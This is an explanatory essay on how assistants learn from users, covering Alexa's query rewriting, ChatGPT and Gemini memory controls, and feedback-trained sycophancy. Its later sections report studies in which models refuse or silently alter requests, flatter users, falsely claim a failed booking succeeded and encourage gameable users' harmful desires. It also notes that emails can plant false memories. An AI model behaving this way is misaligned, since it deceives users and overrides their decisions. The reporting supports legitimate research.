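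Human annotators checked 5,679 of the rewrites before launch and judged 93.4 per cent of them accurate. A neural network trained on customers' rephrasings scored 55.2 per cent on the same requests. One of its weaknesses was that it couldn't identify requests that already worked without rewriting.

The main result was a win/loss ratio of 11.8, the number of rewrites that improved the customer's experience divided by the number that made it worse. Three months after launch, the team compared how customers fared with and without each rewrite, and counted only statistically significant differences. About one in 13 of the rewrites with a significant effect made the experience worse. The ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, however many people received it, so it doesn't measure what share of customers were worse off.

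The other result was a fall of more than 30 per cent in the defect rate, the share of requests that leave the customer dissatisfied. A separate model estimates this rate from what the customer said and how Alexa responded. For over two weeks, the team compared rewritten requests with similar ones that it left unchanged. If 40 in every 100 of these requests failed without rewriting, fewer than 28 would fail with it. The figure applies only to requests that the system had a rewrite for.

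These are Amazon's own figures, and both depend on guesses about whether customers were satisfied. But they are large and come from live use. Many people no longer had to repeat themselves, and having to keep repeating a command is also a loss of control.

### Why Alexa did not ask first

Ponnusamy and colleagues didn't want Alexa to ask before each rewrite because they considered the question itself "friction", their word for anything that gets in the customer's way. Fan, Cho and colleagues, who built a successor, agreed in *Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI* (2021), and so concluded that rewrites had to be very accurate.

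This argument is reasonable for music. If all rewrites were equally common, asking every time would mean about a dozen unnecessary questions for each harmful rewrite it prevented. And a customer who gets the wrong song can say "stop" within seconds.

It is weaker for other requests because the 2019 score, unlike Horvitz's rule, does not factor in how much harm a wrong action would do. A wrong song and a wrong door count equally as failures. Amazon's later list of successful rewrites includes "turn off that door", which became "turn off back door".

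Some errors are also hard to notice. A customer can often catch a wrong song or light, because Alexa often announces what it is about to play and the customer can see which light came on. But one of the successor's rewrites changed a question about the temperature in Wilkeson to one about Wilkerson. The change was correct for that customer, but if it had been wrong, the customer might have accepted another town's temperature, and the log would have recorded a success.

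The papers don't describe any message that tells customers about a rewrite, or any setting that turns rewriting off. Amazon told a US senator in a letter that customers can review transcripts of their requests in the Voice History feature. A transcript that doesn't match what Alexa did suggests that something changed, but few people would check one for something as minor as a song.

Customers can stop the action and rephrase. Adding an artist's name often gets around an unwanted rewrite, because the longer request no longer matches the entry in the table. The system also uses these corrections as data. Before each update, the software compared the estimated failure rates with and without the rewrite, and blocked the rewrite if it did significantly worse.

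This protects customers as a group better than it protects any one of them. Suppose a rewrite raises a command's failure rate from 20 to 30 per cent. A standard test at the paper's significance level of 0.01 would need about 250 uses of each version to detect the difference. A popular command reaches that number quickly, but a rare one might take months. Someone whose request is unusual can keep saying "stop" without having much effect on the table. Amazon's engineers can remove a rewrite by deleting one entry, which is far easier than undoing a change to a model's weights.

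### How successful rewrites disappeared

Once Alexa began rewriting requests, it also changed the logs it learned from. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) reported that this could undo good rewrites and entrench bad ones.

Their first example is "play theme", a common mishearing of requests for Lorde's song "Team". Customers corrected it, and the software learned to rewrite it as "play team by lorde". People then heard the right song and stopped complaining. But the chain left out the rewrite, so it showed "play theme" followed by success. The software therefore treated "play theme" as working by itself and dropped the rewrite. The error came back, customers complained again, and the software relearned the rewrite.

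The Imagine Dragons example can illustrate the timing. Suppose the rewrite succeeds for 90 in 100 customers and nobody rephrases any more. Suppose also that the number of requests is the same every day and the software weights each of the last 90 days equally. The original's apparent success rate then rises from 0.10 while the rewrite's score falls from 0.36. They cross at about 0.28 after some 20 days, and the rewrite disappears. It returns about 70 days later, when those 20 successful days start to drop out of the 90-day window. The actual timing would depend on many other details, and the 2022 paper gives no figure for it.

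This makes Alexa seriously unpredictable for a customer. A command works for weeks, stops working and later recovers, although the customer hasn't changed anything and no engineer decided on the change. This happens because the customer has no reason to complain while the rewrite works.

One remedy, including every rewrite in the chain as if the customer had said it, causes the opposite problem. Suppose "play la da dee" works well, but part of the system wrongly rewrites it as "play lady". When customers stop the song or try again, the chain shows "play la da dee" leading to "play lady" and then to a stop or retry. The original command looks faulty because of Alexa's rewrite. Customers then have to say something like "play la da dee by cody simpson" to get their song, and the software may recover slowly or never.

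### The repair and what it left open

Ponnusamy and colleagues fixed this by weighting each rewrite in the chain according to the evidence for it. For each rewrite, the software estimates the probability, a, that customers do better with it than without it. The software also calculates a relevance score, r, between 0 and 1, which is meant to be low when the customer's next request looks or sounds much like the rewrite, since this suggests that the rewrite didn't give the customer what they wanted.

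The move from the original request to the rewrite gets a weight of a, and the move from the rewrite to the customer's next request gets a × r. The direct move from the original request to the next request gets one minus the product of those two weights.

If a is 0.9 and r is 0.8, the three weights are 0.9, 0.72 and about 0.35. The rewrite stays visible in the chain, so it gets most of the credit for a success. If a is 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.08 and about 0.99. The software then treats the session almost as if the rewrite had never happened, and no longer counts "play lady" against "play la da dee".

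The software estimates *a* from the customer's own history if there is enough of it. Otherwise, it uses results from all customers or, failing that, results for similar changes, such as adding an artist's name.

The team used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the new model picked good rewrites while avoiding bad ones. It scored 27.45 per cent higher than the old model. The new model got better as the team retrained it on new logs, while the old one got worse. In nearly six weeks of live tests, the new model had fewer defects than the old one, with reductions ranging from 22.73 per cent in German to 31.22 per cent in French. It needed about 8 per cent more computing.

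The repair made the command mapping less stable in one respect. Over 30 days, the new model changed its preferred rewrite for common requests more often than the old one did. The researchers count this as a benefit because it lets Alexa follow changes in what people want, but it also makes Alexa less predictable for customers who want the same words to do the same thing every time.

They also acknowledge a risk with popular rewrites. If a rewrite has worked for a great many people and suddenly becomes wrong, it might take a similar amount of negative feedback to outweigh its record, and many customers could get bad results in the meantime. To limit this, Amazon relied on separate checks that it updated more often. For rare requests, the model tends to follow whichever group of customers is largest in that round of training, unless another part of the system has learned about the individual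 customer.

### Personal histories, random trials and questions

Fan and colleagues' successor does learn about the individual. It searches two collections of past requests, one from all customers and one from the customer who is speaking, each covering about 30 days. If both produce a rewrite, the personal one takes priority. For most people "turn on cam" refers to a camera, but for someone who often uses a device named "kim", Alexa can rewrite it as "turn on kim". This is closer to Maes's idea of learning from one's own user, and the customer has a better chance of working out where the rewrite came from. The rewrite could still annoy that customer if they later bought a camera.

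The shared search reduced defects by 13 per cent, and adding the personal one reduced them by a further 4 per cent. With both running, the number of rewrites rose by 46 per cent. The shared search also introduced 75 per cent more previously unused rewrites each week than the 2019 system did. Customers therefore had more changes to anticipate, including changes to requests that merely resembled an earlier one, whereas the old system needed an exact match.

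Liu, Guo and colleagues describe in *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* how Amazon combined these methods with a third, which generates wordings that no customer has used. Over six weeks, Alexa rewrote between 5.2 and 5.3 per cent of all requests. Defects were about 18 per cent less common among these requests than in a comparison group, made up of the 2 per cent of eligible requests that Alexa deliberately left unchanged.

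A model called the feedback interpreter predicts whether each request left the customer dissatisfied, based on up to two exchanges before it and two after. Alexa learns from these predictions, which are also used to measure whether the learning helped, so an error in the model could affect both. To check the model, people labelled 20,000 requests. Defects fell by 17.1 per cent according to their labels and by 19.8 per cent according to the interpreter. The two figures are fairly close, but the people were also judging from records and sometimes had to guess what the customer wanted.

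Liu and colleagues found that about 93 per cent of the feedback on defective requests was implicit. Most of these customers were just trying to get what they had asked for, not to teach Alexa. Only 2.5 per cent was explicit feedback that customers volunteered, such as "no, not that song", and 4.5 per cent came in response to a question from Alexa.

The framework can also deal with bad rewrites without waiting for a new model, which can take hours or days to arrive. This matters because the usual meaning of a song title can change overnight. For example, Alexa may have learned to rewrite "play Fearless" as "play Fearless by Taylor Swift" when another artist has a hit with the same name. For each request, the system lists its options, which are the original wording, the proposed rewrites and asking the customer. It gives each option a range of plausible success rates based on past results,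 draws a random value from each range and takes the option with the highest value.

If a rewrite has succeeded three times and failed once, and the original wording has succeeded once and failed three times, Alexa's random draw will usually select the rewrite but will still select the original about one time in ten. These experiments can help Alexa detect changed circumstances, and they become rarer as results accumulate. By design, then, the same words can produce different actions, and a customer who repeats a command to find out how Alexa will respond may be seeing the result of a random draw.

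Alexa can now ask "Did you mean play Staring at the Sun?" before it acts, or ask afterwards whether it answered the question. If the customer rejects the proposed rewrite, the system keeps that rewrite as an example of what not to do. This partly answers the objection to the 2019 design, at least for the requests where Alexa asks.

### Control over the recordings

Announcing a case against Amazon in May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that deleting Alexa recordings had not worked as Amazon promised. Customers might expect deletion to give them control over what Alexa learns. The Justice Department had filed a complaint on the FTC's behalf, alleging that Amazon broke children's privacy law and misled Alexa users about deletion.

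According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion. Even then, the FTC explained in a post for businesses, Amazon deleted files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere in a form it could use to develop products. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. The FTC said their recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults.

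Amazon settled for $25 million. The Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* says the order requires Amazon to delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. The order also bars Amazon from creating or improving products with voice data that a customer has asked it to delete. The announcements don't mention rewriting, but transcripts are the kind of data the rewriting system learned from.

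The terms the FTC announced restrict Amazon's future use of data but do not require it to reverse what Alexa had already learned. This matters less for the rewriting table, because the software works from about three months of logs and older requests drop out. But when users delete their own history, rewrites that come from other people's requests remain.

In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a different control, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had let some customers have their audio processed on the device instead of in Amazon's cloud. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported that the option would end on 28 March. Amazon said Alexa's new generative AI features needed the cloud.

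Few customers lost anything directly. The option worked only in the United States and on three Echo models, and Amazon told reporters that 0.03 per cent of customers used it, according to PC Gamer. Amazon moved them to "Don't save recordings", which sends audio to the cloud and deletes it after processing. SC Media's *Amazon to remove local voice processing for Echo devices* reported that this setting would also turn off Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, so customers who refused to have their recordings stored would lose some personalisation.

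The consequences of a misunderstood request grew with Alexa+, the generative version that Amazon was introducing at the time. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reported that it could recognise individual voices through Voice ID, handle more complicated calendar requests, work with Ring home security systems and buy products. A misunderstanding could therefore result in a purchase or a changed appointment, as well as the wrong song.

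As of May 2026, Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* told customers they could review and delete their voice recordings, transcripts and typed requests. These controls don't include a list of the meanings Alexa has learned for customers' words. Amazon's papers on rewriting describe the older Alexa, so it is unclear whether Alexa+ still replaces requests this way or has a language model interpret them.

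## ChatGPT and Gemini: what an assistant remembers about its user

ChatGPT and Gemini store facts about each user. Unlike Amazon with Alexa, OpenAI and Google now offer a summary of what the assistant has learned, which users can read and correct. Someone who has moved house can fix the old address in a minute, without waiting for other customers to complain about the same mistake. But the same fact may be stored in several places, and correcting it doesn't guarantee that the assistant's answers will change.

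### How a chat becomes a memory

OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first memory feature in April 2024. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote short notes called saved memories during a conversation. It relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", to decide when to write one. The low share of direct commands in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* suggests that the cues were often weaker in practice.

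In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that condenses a user's past chats into a description of the user. The user doesn't have to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. OpenAI began rolling out a much stronger version in June 2026. In late October, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Some users can still switch back to the older list of saved notes.

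Gemini makes a similar distinction between saved instructions and past chats. Users can save instructions such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says these instructions stay until the user deletes them. A separate feature, Memory, uses past chats to generate what Google calls "personalised insights".

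Saved notes are easier to control than inferred profiles because the user can read the whole list, and a note mostly stays the same until someone changes it. A profile covers far more, but the software keeps revising it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* therefore advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to always keep in mind.

When the user sends a message, the software looks for stored information that seems relevant and supplies it to the model along with the message. In OpenAI's example, someone who once said they like Thai food asks "What should I have for lunch?" The model gets the question and the preference, so it is more likely to suggest Thai food.

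Memory is less dependable than an ordinary setting. A mail filter stops every message from a blocked address, but a memory that the user avoids dairy only makes a cheese recipe less likely, because the memory is just one piece of the text that the model works from. ChatGPT also doesn't search the user's history for every response, so a fact that shaped one answer may be missing from the next.

### The case for memory

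The most obvious benefit of memory is that users don't have to repeat themselves. OpenAI's post gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general checklist and leaves the photographer to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it already has details of the camera, housing and flashes, and recommends a particular trigger.

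OpenAI chose that example to promote the feature, but it also published test results. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's success rate at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 system to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. Its score for taking account of preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent. These are the company's own tests, so they don't show how often memory helps in everyday use, but the improvement is large.

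Memory can also give the user more control over what the assistant does. Google's notice says that Gemini's mobile apps use people's data to help them call or message the right contact, which would be useful for a request like "tell Anna".

Another argument for memory, from Joshi's *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* (2025), is that people can understand its effect on an assistant's behaviour more easily than they can understand weights or training data. A user can read a stored note such as "is vegetarian", see that it's wrong and delete it. This is a good reason to think that learning needn't reduce control, as long as users can see what the assistant has stored and their edits change what it does.

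### Gemini's Memory summary

In November 2026 Google was rolling out a page in Gemini called Memory summary. Before that, users could review and delete their chats but had limited ways to see or change individual facts in its memory. The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* reports that some had complained about this on Google's developer forum.

Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains how a user can make Gemini forget a detail such as an old phone number. In the web app, the user opens Settings, then Personal Intelligence, then Memory summary. Gemini generates a bulleted list of the main details it has gathered, sorted into categories such as work and interests. The user clicks the pencil icon, deletes the number from the text, and saves the change. They can also type a request asking Gemini to drop it.

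Gemini keeps a timestamped history of changes to the summary, so a user who finds a wrong detail may be able to work out which conversation it came from. Microsoft's adaptive menus, by comparison, kept a record of each user's habits that the user could erase but not read.

Not all users have the Memory summary page. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported on 10 November that Google officially supported it for adults in the United States with a Google AI plan. It also worked on a free account outside the country, in desktop and mobile browsers but not in the Gemini mobile app. India TV News' *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool* cites a Google support note that lists the mobile app, so the rollout may have been incomplete.

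According to the note, the user must also be signed in to a personal account with Memory and "Keep activity" turned on. "Keep activity" saves chats to the account. Gemini's memory itself is available to more people than the note covers. 9to5Google found that Google appeared to have rolled it out widely, so some people may have a profile that Google hasn't yet promised to show them. They can still delete the chats used to create it.

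### Deleting and switching off

Switching Memory off in Gemini stops it from adding new facts but, as Engadget points out, doesn't delete what it has already learned. The user has to remove those details in the Memory summary or delete the chats they came from.

According to Google's stated requirements, the summary is available only while Memory is on, so a user who turns Memory off before deleting the entries might lose access to the page they need. It is safer to delete the entries first.

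Even deleting an entry may not be enough to stop Gemini from personalising answers with information from a past chat. Google's notice says the user should delete the chat itself. In the phone number example, this means finding the conversation in which the user mentioned the number. If Gemini found the number in an email, deleting the email might not take effect for days. Google's human reviewers also read some chats, which the company disconnects from the user's account and keeps for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

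ChatGPT also stores facts in several places, which complicates deletion. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete both, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

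Some of ChatGPT's controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject, which may be all someone wants after a divorce, but it doesn't delete the source of the information. Turning Memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns Memory back on.

If the user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats to be deleted within 30 days but keeps saved memories. "Delete and turn off memory" removes the information shown in the summary and switches the feature off in one step, which avoids the possible trap in Gemini. It doesn't delete past chats.

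Users mostly have to trust that deletion works. Kumari's *AI memory explained* quotes Sriram Subramanya, chief executive of Integra Software Services, who says users can rarely verify that a deletion has reached every layer of a system. This is an executive's opinion, not a test result, but the US government's case over Alexa recordings gives people some reason to worry.

### Temporary chats

Keeping something out of memory is simpler than removing it later. Both ChatGPT and Gemini offer temporary chats for this purpose. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours and doesn't train its models on them. Temporary ChatGPT chats don't create or update memories, but if a user saves one, it becomes a regular chat that can then be used for memory.

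ChatGPT's temporary chats can still draw on existing memories. Users choose whether to allow this before starting a chat and can't change the choice afterward. To get an answer unaffected by their history, they have to select "Unpersonalized". Even then, OpenAI says it may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

The main drawback is that the user has to know in advance that a conversation will become sensitive. A person who asks about a headache and ends up describing a long illness will often realise this too late, and then have to find and delete what they said.

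### Memories that go out of date or come from someone else

A memory that was true when the assistant stored it can be out of date by the time it's used. In OpenAI's example, a user at home in California asks for takeaway that evening, and ChatGPT suggests places in Singapore because it still treats the user as being on a trip there. Saved memories could also conflict with each other, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*.

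The newer system tries to fix this by rewriting memories as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's score on questions where the date matters rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026.

Automatic rewriting saves the user a lot of upkeep but makes the assistant's behaviour less predictable. A user who had checked every entry in the old list could be fairly confident about what it would contain the next week. Now the software may revise the profile in the background, much as Maes's mail agents recalculated their weights overnight, and the user has to reread the summary to see whether it has changed.

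Inferred memories can also be wrong from the start. An assistant might record a user as vegetarian because they planned a vegetarian dinner for a friend. Other memories are accurate but are used in the wrong context. Joshi worries that a medical disclosure in one chat could influence a work email drafted in another and reveal a disability to an employer. She wants users to be able to tell an assistant to use health conversations only when they ask for health advice.

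OpenAI's project-only memory, which its help page describes for workplaces in regulated industries, comes close to this. Chats within a project can refer only to each other, and chats outside it can't refer to them. This works if the user has already sorted their conversations into projects.

Memory can also pick up things that other people wrote, because it draws on emails and files. Someone could use such content to plant a false memory. A false memory may do more harm than a false statement in an email, because the assistant can keep using it in unrelated conversations long after the user has forgotten the email. Anirban Mukherji, who runs the company miniOrange, told Kumari that once an assistant has standing access to personal data, an attacker might not only break into one account but also manipulate the assistant into acting across everything it is connected to. Reading the memory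 summary is only a partial defence, since a planted memory may not appear there.

### Whether an edit changes the answers

According to OpenAI's help page, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it or taken from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT's Sources feature can list the past chats, memories and files that contributed to a particular answer. If ChatGPT recommends a restaurant in the wrong city, Sources might lead the user to the chat responsible. But OpenAI says this list may also be incomplete, so a user could correct everything they can see and still get answers based on information that isn't shown.

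An assistant can also store a preference correctly but not follow it. While writing her article in July 2025, Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her reflective questions one at a time instead of in a list. ChatGPT saved several versions of the instruction, such as "User prefers to be asked diagnostic questions one by one", but it "didn't reliably follow through". She concluded that neither telling ChatGPT in a chat nor editing its memory settings was enough. She suggested that the field for describing ChatGPT's traits might work better, but didn't report trying it.

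Joshi's trial was informal and had no count of successes and failures, so it shows that a saved preference can fail but not how often. OpenAI has since replaced the memory system she used. The company's own figures suggest that the problem has shrunk, but the 2026 system still fell short on almost 29 per cent of the company's tests of whether it follows preferences. Those tests may be harder or easier than Joshi's request, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

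A saved preference can fail because the software didn't retrieve it or because the model received it but didn't follow it. The user sees only the entry in the settings and the wrong answer, so they can't tell whether rewording the entry would help. CALO's testers had a similar complaint.

Editing memory therefore influences what the assistant does but doesn't fully determine it. That's probably good enough for a preference about style, but someone with a serious food allergy should still mention it when asking for a recipe and check the ingredients.

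### When earlier conversation overrides a new request

User memory profiles can also increase sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or useful, according to research by Jain and colleagues cited in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026). Information about someone's opinions makes it easier for an assistant to produce an answer they will like. Correcting the profile wouldn't help, because every entry might be accurate.

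Yang's own study is about a different failure, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user said or did earlier and too little to their current request. Yang collected 118 public reports of problems involving users' history or intentions. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, and accused them of procrastinating. In another, an engineering student said an assistant refused to help choose aerospace components while they were logged in, but gave detailed help with the same request when they were logged out. Yang selected these reports, so they don't show how common the problem is. The student's history also may not have caused the refusal.

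Users sometimes want an assistant to stick to an earlier instruction. A programmer who was trying to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. This user had set the rule, whereas in the other cases the assistant had drawn its own conclusions.

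Yang then tested six models in a controlled setting. Each model talked with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. Over ten rounds, the executive defended the decision, wavered about it or came to regret it. The executive then asked for a text that went against the conversation: an email offering Alex the job back if they had defended the decision or wavered, or an announcement ruling out Alex's return if they had come to regret it. Yang ran each of the three versions 15 times per model, for a total of 45 requests per model.

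In a second scenario, a founder spent ten turns planning a company's stock market listing with the model, then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Yang ran this scenario 15 times per model.

| Model | Wrote the text about Alex (of 45) | Of those, made unrequested changes | Board email as asked (of 15) | Board email with a different decision | No board email |
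|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

When Yang gave five of these models the requests about Alex in a new conversation with no history, they wrote the text all 130 times. (Gemini was no longer available for this test.) This is strong evidence that the models held back because of the earlier conversation rather than the requests themselves.

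Holding back can be reasonable. In the 41 cases where Claude didn't write the text about Alex, it refused outright three times and asked the executive to explain or reconsider 38 times. A good colleague might do the same if someone suddenly reversed a major decision without saying why. Yang didn't test what the models would do if the executive gave a reason. The user can also see that the text is missing and insist on it.

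Changes inside the text are more worrying because the user may not notice them. DeepSeek nearly always wrote what the executive asked for, but in 28 cases it added apologies, self-blame or conciliatory language. In the stock market scenario, 36 of the 90 responses were emails to the board about a pause, a delay or a plan to resume later, although the founder had decided to stay private. Only nine gave the founder's decision correctly.

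Yang ran an experiment with 360 adults in the United States to test whether people notice such changes. They imagined managing a $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Later in the scenario, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants chose to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies and varied how it responded to this request.

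When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 53 of 60 people sent it. For another 60 people, it wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, and didn't point out the difference. In this group, 45 people sent the suspension letter, although the full text was on their screens, and seven sent a letter that cancelled the investment. On average, this group rated the assistant as hardly questioning their decision, much like the group whose assistant had complied.

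Some of the 45 may have been happy with the change. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted a suspension, while 11 still said they wanted to cancel. But these final answers are a poor guide to what people wanted when they sent the letter, so they don't show that only those 11 lost control of the decision. In the group that got the right letter, 26 of 60 also said afterwards that they wanted a suspension. Only seven people in that group had sent nothing, so at least 19 must have sent a cancellation and then said they wanted a suspension.

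The firmer result is that most people who had just given a clear instruction sent a letter that didn't carry it out. They might have read more carefully with real money at stake. They also couldn't edit the letter themselves. They could ask the assistant to change it, and it would correct the decision if they specifically asked for that.

In the remaining four groups, the assistant objected openly or asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view first. Between 47 and 61 per cent of these participants sent a letter, and every letter was a cancellation. Whether an objection cited the participant's own earlier reasons had no detectable effect on sending. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when an assistant resists or alters a request than about the influence of history itself.

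Even when the assistant asked politely, sending fell to 61 per cent, from 88 per cent when it complied. Horvitz had also treated asking as having a downside. Yang suggests that assistants should save questions for decisions with high enough stakes. Yang also suggests that they should tell the user, outside the document, about any important departure from a request and get explicit approval. Disclosure seems more valuable than limiting questions, because it would let users delegate quickly without checking every line for a changed decision.

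All the history in these experiments came from a single long conversation. A user in that situation can open a new chat, where the models in Yang's comparison followed instructions. Yang considers it plausible that stored memory has the same effect as a long conversation, but didn't test this. If it does, the user will need a new chat that doesn't draw on memory.

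## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' ratings

Starting a new chat does not change behaviour that comes from the model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer second account, published on 2 May, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage. Most of what outsiders know about the training comes from the second account.

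### What changed, and what the tests missed

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and memory. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is an informed guess, since OpenAI describes no test that removed only the ratings.

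Before the release, the updated model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new model while others kept the old one. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn better ratings will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers have improved.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, because nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it either. The company chose to trust users' positive reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later described as the wrong call.

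Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI admitted that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so people who noticed the difference had little information to explain it.

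Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The change reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It said it would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, including a choice of default personalities. The company was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour.

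By early 2026, users could choose a response style and adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm, as ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good* reported. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* now cover changes as small as an update to GPT-5.2 Instant's response style. They also describe the tone and conversational flow of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, as directly reflecting user feedback, which could mean that OpenAI trained the model on ratings or that staff read complaints.

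The promise to block bad launches is harder for outsiders to check, because a company can run a sycophancy test and still set the passing score too low.

### How adding up ratings can favour flattery

Suppose that a model can give two kinds of answer to someone who asks about a weak business plan. The scores are illustrative.

| Answer | Quality | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

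Let the reward be the quality score plus w times the ratings score. The honest answer's reward is 0.8 + 0.5w, and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.9w. The two are equal when 0.2 = 0.4w, so w = 0.5. The honest answer has the higher reward below that weight (1.00 to 0.96 at w = 0.4), and the flattering answer has the higher reward above it (1.14 to 1.10 at w = 0.6).

The flattering answer can also score higher without anyone raising the weight on ratings. If that weight stays at 0.4 but other changes reduce the weight on quality from 1 to 0.7, the honest answer scores 0.56 + 0.20 = 0.76 and the flattering one scores 0.42 + 0.36 = 0.78. This matches OpenAI's account, in which the main signal lost influence.

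Even a gap of 0.02 matters, because its effect builds up as training repeats the comparison many times. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general condition. Sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are more common among the model's high-reward answers than among its answers overall. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are flattering but 50% of its highest-scoring answers are, training will push it towards flattery.

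The example assumes that people rate flattery highly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence for this from an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

These people may all be careful and honest. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for their plan may have enjoyed the answer and found it encouraging. But they rate it before they know how the plan turns out, and usually without seeing the honest answer they could have had.

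Like the scores behind Alexa's rewrites, ratings don't reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a user asks for ten opinions and gets flattery every time. Nine of the questions are about things like a birthday poem, and the user likes the answers and gives them a thumbs-up. The tenth is about whether to leave a job, and the flattering answer leads to a bad decision. Even if the user later gives that answer a thumbs-down, the count is nine to one in favour of flattery. Yet the user might have preferred honest advice about the job to all nine compliments.

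### Williams and colleagues' simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had shown how training on ratings could go much further wrong. The researchers started with small open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved well in nearly all the scenarios before training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model on both well-rated and badly rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model and repeated the process.

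In one scenario, the user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as a temptation to take drugs. Williams and colleagues made only some of the users "gameable", meaning they would rate an answer highly if it encouraged those desires. The model also received a short description of each user, in which the gameable ones were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model came to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when these users weren't described as gullible.

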